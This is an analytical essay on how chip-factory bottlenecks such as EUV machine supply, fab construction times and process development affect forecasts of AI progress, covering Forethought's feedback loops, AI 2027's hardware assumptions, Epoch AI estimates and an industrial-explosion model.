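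At 150°C the same amount of ageing would take 300 hours. But a hotter chip may fail in ways it never would in normal use, and E differs from one kind of wear to another. For a new material, engineers have to measure E by running tests at several temperatures. AI might predict a test's final result from small changes in the first 100 hours, provided that no new kind of wear begins later.

These tests are a smaller obstacle than repeated full runs, because they add weeks rather than years and a fab can run them while it works on yield. A chipmaker in a hurry could also ship AI chips before the tests end and promise to replace any that fail, since data centres already replace faulty accelerators. But it might have to replace a very large number if the tests then found a serious fault.

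## Forecasts of AI progress: what they assume about chip factories

Some forecasters expect that within a year of automating AI research, AI will far outperform people at nearly everything. Others expect this to take a decade or more and require vastly more chips. If a fab takes three years to build, that delay hardly matters in the first forecast but could determine the timeline in the second.

### Three feedback loops

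In an intelligence explosion, AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design even better ones, until progress becomes extremely fast. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive one.

In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and anything else that needs no new hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so the same number of fabs can make better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the fabs, along with the mines and suppliers they depend on, so more chips are made.

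| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Months to bring a new technology into a fab, then many months to make a stock of chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build new fabs | 80% |

A loop accelerates if doubling what goes into it more than doubles what comes out. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, and any improvement in their design raises output further. Forethought therefore considers the production loop the most likely to accelerate, although that loop has the longest delay. It puts the chance of acceleration at 75 percent if the software and chip technology loops work together, and at 90 percent if all three do. It calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out obstacles such as regulation and war.

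The 65 percent figure for chip technology relies on the historical record, in which each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research led to about five doublings of computing per dollar. But those inputs included test wafers and machines as well as engineers' thinking, and AI would supply only the thinking. Forethought therefore expects a smaller return, though probably still more than one doubling.

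The return may be much smaller for process development. In the earlier example, making the analysis ten times faster made a full learning cycle only about 1.3 times faster. Chip designers can test most of their ideas on computers, so AI should help them more. Forethought notes that Nvidia's design work turns around much faster than ASML's research, which affects chips only after ASML has built new machines and fabs have installed them. A single probability for chip technology therefore combines two activities that AI may speed up by very different amounts.

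### A fab engineer's estimate

An engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States has published a much more modest estimate. The engineer assumes that AI could do all desk work at ten times human speed. Growth in advanced capacity, meaning 7 nm and below, would then rise from 14 percent a year to between 16.8 and 18.2 percent over the next two or three years. After three years, capacity would have grown by 59 to 65 percent instead of 48 percent, making it 8 to 11 percent larger than without the AI.

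Most of the engineer's reasons appear in the cases above: ASML's machines are scarce, and engineers can't improve yield without running wafers. Some construction steps also take a fixed time. Concrete, for example, needs about a month to reach full strength.

The engineer thinks that even humanoid robots would add little. Fabs already process and move wafers automatically, and people mainly maintain and repair the machines. A robot that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses, so a fab would test it for months before relying on it. Technicians are in short supply, but training one takes two months to two years, so companies could fix that shortage faster than they could get more EUV machines.

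This reasoning agrees with most of the evidence from real fabs, but its numbers are weak. The engineer calls the estimate a guess and doesn't calculate it from the bottlenecks. The article also gives ASML's output as about 65 EUV machines a year in one place and 65 a quarter in others. The yearly figure is right and the quarterly one is four times too high, but the estimate doesn't depend on either.

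The 14 percent baseline is also out of date, because it comes from a projection that the trade body SEMI made before the expansion of 2026. In May 2026 TSMC projected that its capacity for 2 nm and A16, the next process, would grow by 70 percent a year from 2026 to 2028, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030*. That capacity would almost triple in two years, but from a small base, because 2 nm production is new. EUV capacity is a fairer comparison. On the assumptions used earlier, ASML's plans would increase it by about 38 percent in 2027.

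Ordinary demand may therefore have raised growth by more than the engineer expected from AI. The 14 percent evidently reflected how much capacity chipmakers wanted as well as how much they could build. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. ASML currently plans for about 110 in 2028.

### Slow at first, fast later

The engineer and Forethought could both be right, because they are describing different periods. At 18.2 percent growth a year, capacity doubles in about 4.1 years. If each later doubling takes 20 percent less time than the one before, as robots take over more of the work and get better at it, the first eightfold increase takes ten years, the next takes five, and the third takes less than three. At a steady 14 percent a year, every eightfold increase would take 16 years.

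For the first three years, this accelerating path is almost the same as the engineer's forecast, so slow growth at the start would be poor evidence for or against an explosion later. The 20 percent is only an assumption, and nobody could measure it until at least two doublings had happened.

Forethought calls a path like this its gradual scenario. In its bumpy scenario, a software explosion makes AI roughly a thousand times more efficient and then stalls, and further progress has to wait for hardware. In its rapid scenario, software improves at least a millionfold, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the hardware delays before software progress slows.

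The rapid scenario is the hardest to judge from past experience with fabs. An AI that much more capable could try to build fabs everywhere as fast as TSMC did in Tainan, or cut the time wafers spend queueing. But shortening the remaining four to six weeks of processing would require different machines or a different process.

### What AI 2027 assumed

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI takes over research at a leading American company during 2027 and is superhuman by the end of the year. Dean (2025) set out the scenario's hardware assumptions in *Compute Forecast*. He expected the total computing power of the world's AI chips to grow 2.25-fold a year, or tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027. Each year, chips would provide 1.35 times as much computing power per unit of area, and factories would produce 1.65 times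 as much chip area.

Dean based the 1.65 figure on packaging and HBM capacity. He expected both to double every year, then divided by 1.2 because newer packages and taller memory stacks are harder to make. He thought wafers were very unlikely to limit chip output before the end of 2027, since AI chips had used at most 3 percent of TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm capacity in 2023. After 2027, he expected a wafer shortage to slow growth in chip output to about 1.25-fold a year.

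These assumptions have held up fairly well. If TSMC meets its plans, CoWoS capacity will have grown 1.7- to 1.9-fold a year between the end of 2024 and 2027, slightly less than the annual doubling Dean assumed. Doubling his 3 percent twice gives 12 percent for 2025, the same as Epoch AI's later estimate for the four largest designers. He was too optimistic about 3 nm capacity, which became scarce in 2026.

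Total computing power may have grown faster than Dean expected. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Dean's figure for AI data centres in 2025 was 15 gigawatts, while Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about AI and Europe, gives about 30 gigawatts for the start of 2026. The two figures may not count the same things, but AI 2027 doesn't seem to have overestimated the supply of hardware.

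AI 2027 also relies very little on AI to help make that hardware. Dean assumed that AI-designed chips would raise the average efficiency of the chips made in 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, a gain of 9 percent. In the forecast, the leading company has 40 times as much computing power by December 2027 because the world's supply grows tenfold and the company's share of it grows fourfold.

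Slower factory expansion would therefore have delayed the scenario's events only slightly. If chip output had grown 1.4-fold a year from 2024 instead of 1.65-fold, the world would have about a third less AI computing power at the end of 2027. The leading company's computing power grows 3.4-fold a year in the scenario, so having a third less would put it about four months behind.

### The later updates

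The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) is a mathematical model of AI research. It allows for slower growth in computing power but leaves out any automation of hardware research and chip production. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, roughly adjusted its results for this and other omissions. With his settings, the model gave a 43 percent chance that AI would go from automating all coding at a leading company to superintelligence in less than three years, which he raised to 60 percent. He raised the chance of this happening in less than one year only from 26 to 30 percent.

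Lifland thinks a year might be long enough for automated hardware work to make a substantial difference. It could be long enough if the difference comes from new chip designs and better use of existing machines, but a fab ordered at the start of that year would contribute nothing. Even after three years, the fab would probably just be starting production, so his larger correction for that period also has to come mostly from other sources. Some of it comes from automation in the rest of the economy, which the correction also covers.

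In some of the model's simulations, software progress stalls and AI needs more computing power to reach superintelligence. Chip factories matter far more in those cases, and the AI Futures Project has lowered its expectations for them. According to Europe 2031, the group's 2025 forecast reached 435 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030. Another version of the Europe 2031 page, apparently a draft, gives the group's newer figure as 300 gigawatts. If capacity were growing only 1.25-fold a year by then, going from 300 to 435 gigawatts would take another 20 months.

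Europe 2031 attributes the slowdown mainly to the limited supply of EUV machines. It forecasts that annual growth, which was 3.4-fold in the past and is about 2.2-fold now, will fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, when the world would have about 370 gigawatts of AI capacity. As a check, it uses Patel's count of 700 EUV machines to calculate that they could support 780 to 870 gigawatts of new AI capacity between 2026 and 2031 if all their output went to AI, or 390 to 430 if half did. The forecast is close to the lower range, so it depends heavily on AI's share of that output. ASML has also raised its production plans since Patel made his count.

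### Forecasts that need more chips every year

Many forecasts extend past trends in AI progress, and those trends depended on rapid growth in computing power. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates what happens when that growth slows. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that it completes half the time. The forecast uses the formula

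future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

where growth means an exponential rate. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months while computing power grows 3.3-fold a year. If chip output grew 1.25-fold a year and efficiency 1.35-fold, computing power would eventually grow about 1.7-fold a year. On the formula, the time horizon would then double only every nine months.

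The delay increases with the length of the task. If the slowdown began in two years, a milestone eight doublings away would arrive after 42 months instead of 32, and one 12 doublings away after 78 months instead of 48. These results depend on the time horizon staying tied to computing power. If AI made software research much faster, the formula would overestimate the delay.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives another reason for a slowdown. At a small scale, an AI company can rent chips almost immediately or buy them within about six months. As it scales up, it needs new data centres, then more machines in existing fabs, which take about two years, and finally new fabs, which take four to five. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. If the trend at the time had continued, one company would have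 had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

The argument assumes that investors wait to see the returns from one expansion before they pay for the next. If they order ahead instead, a long lead time delays growth but doesn't slow it. A company that doubles its orders every year also doubles its deliveries, whether each order takes one year to arrive or four. Growth slows temporarily when lead times get longer, or if buyers lose confidence.

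Some buyers are ordering ahead. Patel said a large part of Google's roughly $180 billion budget for 2026 was going on deposits for power turbines due in 2028 and 2029 and on data centres for 2027. But TSMC was cautious in 2023 and 2024, so the same supply chain provides evidence for both views. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* forecasts that growth will continue to 2030 on all the main trends, and lists investor sentiment among the most credible reasons why it might not.

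The largest AI developers can also increase their computing power faster than the supply of chips grows by taking a bigger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* suggests that OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power could grow about fourfold in 2026. But a company that started with 10 percent of the world's supply and increased its share by half each year would have all of it in less than six years. Its growth would have to slow to the rate of chip production long before then.

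Funding could run out before factory capacity does. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success. If funding did fall short, chip factories would have spare capacity, and the chip shortage would end because demand had fallen.

### Robots and wartime mobilisation

The strongest objection to all these slow forecasts is that they assume people will keep building fabs roughly as they do now. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) instead assumes an AI that can do all human cognitive work and control robots. Binder used American government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. From these he calculated how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and most of its output went into making more robots, machines and factories.

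He estimates that output could double about once a year, or in well under two years when he includes construction time. He assumes no new technology. Even if robots and computer chips cost ten times as much, the result would hardly change, because they make up a small part of total output.

But if a fab needs an EUV machine whose mirrors few people can make, a robot economy can't get the mirrors sooner just by paying ten times as much. Even 402 categories are too broad to show such a bottleneck. The tables also describe industries that already know how to make their products, so they leave out the time engineers need to get a new process to a good yield.

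Binder suggests that automation could relieve the shortage of skilled people. If robots could do 19 out of 20 tasks, the people released from those jobs could do the remaining one, and output could grow 20-fold before more workers were needed. For making EUV mirrors, the new workers would first need long training. That could delay the expansion by a few years, but it is not a permanent limit.

He also expects growth to start slowly, because the world has few robots and too few machine tools to make more of them quickly. Total production would take several years to double, and electricity generation about four years. His forecast for the early years is therefore compatible with the Samsung engineer's, although he expects far more growth afterwards.

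Governments could also mobilise industry without waiting for such capable AI. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* looked at sudden surges in demand, such as those for weapons in the Second World War and for drones after the war in Ukraine began. In the most comparable cases, production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before. If advanced chip capacity were growing at 14 percent a year, the same acceleration would cut its doubling time from 5.3 years to between 2.4 and 3.8 years. Capacity would then grow by 73 to 137 percent in three years, much more than the Samsung engineer expects from AI.

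However, the AI boom may already have accelerated growth by this much. If the two figures are roughly comparable, a rise from 14 to 38 percent a year means growth is about 2.5 times as fast. A government mobilisation would then start with suppliers already sold out, so it might add much less than it did in industries with idle capacity.

Fabs also take longer to build than ordinary factories. Epoch AI says that new factories in China usually take 10 to 12 months and sometimes only 6 to 9, while Chinese fabs took about 23 months on average in VerWey's data. A mobilisation could still help with permits, installers and guaranteed orders, and would help most if it began several years before the chips were needed.

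### From faster research to more computing

The table gives estimates of how long each route would take to provide more computing power once researchers had something to use. Most of these estimates come from cases and calculations in earlier sections.

| Route | Delay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | Days to about 3 months | Computing power for experiments |
| Wafers reallocated from other products | 3 to 5 months | Memory, and how many wafers are left to take |
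| Upgrades to installed machines, mainly software | 4 to 6 months | Each machine can take an upgrade only once |
| New chip design on an existing process | 7 to 11 months after the design is finished | Wafer supply, and faults in the first version |
| More machines in an existing fab | About 2 years | Supply of machines and floor space |
| New process | 2 to 4 years, then a ramp | Full test runs that have to follow one another |
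| New fab | 2.5 to 5 years, then a ramp | Construction, machines and installers |

Reallocated wafers are delayed by the time it takes to process, package and test them. Upgrades take a few weeks longer because equipment has to be installed. A new design has to go through the fab at least twice, first as a test chip and then in volume. Those two passes take 20 to 30 weeks, and masks, testing and packaging might add 10 to 18 more. A serious fault in the test chip would add another pass.

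The first four routes could all help within about a year, and their combined effect could be large. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of the 3 nm wafers used for phones to AI would allow Nvidia to sell about 700,000 more Rubin chips, according to The Decoder. Suppose AI companies got 1.5 times as many wafers by outbidding other buyers, upgrades raised output by 10 percent, and new designs did 1.5 times as much with each wafer. The computing power of the chips made each year would then rise about 2.5-fold without a new fab, provided memory and packaging kept up, but most of this increase could happen only once.

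Better chip design is the only one of the three that could continue for long, and its potential is disputed. Dean's performance forecast for Nvidia's Rubin chip attributed a 1.7-fold gain to TSMC's newer process and, leaving aside the larger die, only a 1.1-fold gain to miscellaneous improvements. Patel's 20-fold gain from Hopper to Blackwell, on one process node, makes design look far more important. Dean's figures are for raw arithmetic, while Patel's is for how fast the chips run certain large models. If AI designers could keep finding gains like Patel's, slow fabs would hold back AI much less than a count of wafers suggests.

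### Which forecasts the bottleneck constrains

The fabrication bottleneck barely affects forecasts of a software explosion within a year. If software efficiency doubled every month, it would improve about 4,000-fold in a year, and whether the stock of chips grew 1.5-fold or 2.5-fold in that time would make little difference. Most of the chips such an explosion would use are already installed or on order.

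A shortage of computing power could still prevent that explosion from starting. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and in the AI Futures Model, the supply of computing for experiments limits how much automated coding helps. Forethought's 50 percent estimate for the software loop depends partly on how well AI can work around this limit. If experiments are essential, the existing stock of chips matters even if new fabs would arrive too late.

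Forecasts that depend on AI improving its own hardware within one to three years are more constrained. New designs, reallocated wafers and upgrades can raise computing power several-fold in that time. But a forecast is very probably wrong about the date if it assumes that a new process or many new fabs, decided on only after AI takes over the research, will be ready within that period.

Limits on chip fabrication matter most for forecasts that extend the recent growth in computing power well into the 2030s. AI companies can't keep increasing their share of the world's wafers, so growth in their computing power must eventually slow to the rate at which fabs expand and chips improve. If better software alone can't make up for that slowdown, advanced AI could arrive years later than those forecasts suggest.

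The time it takes to build fabs constrains forecasts of a full industrial explosion mainly in their early years. Fabs ordered at the start could be in full production after about five years, and by then robots might be building new ones much faster. Later growth depends on how quickly robots can copy the whole supply chain, including the optics and the skilled work, which is hard to predict from current experience with fabs.
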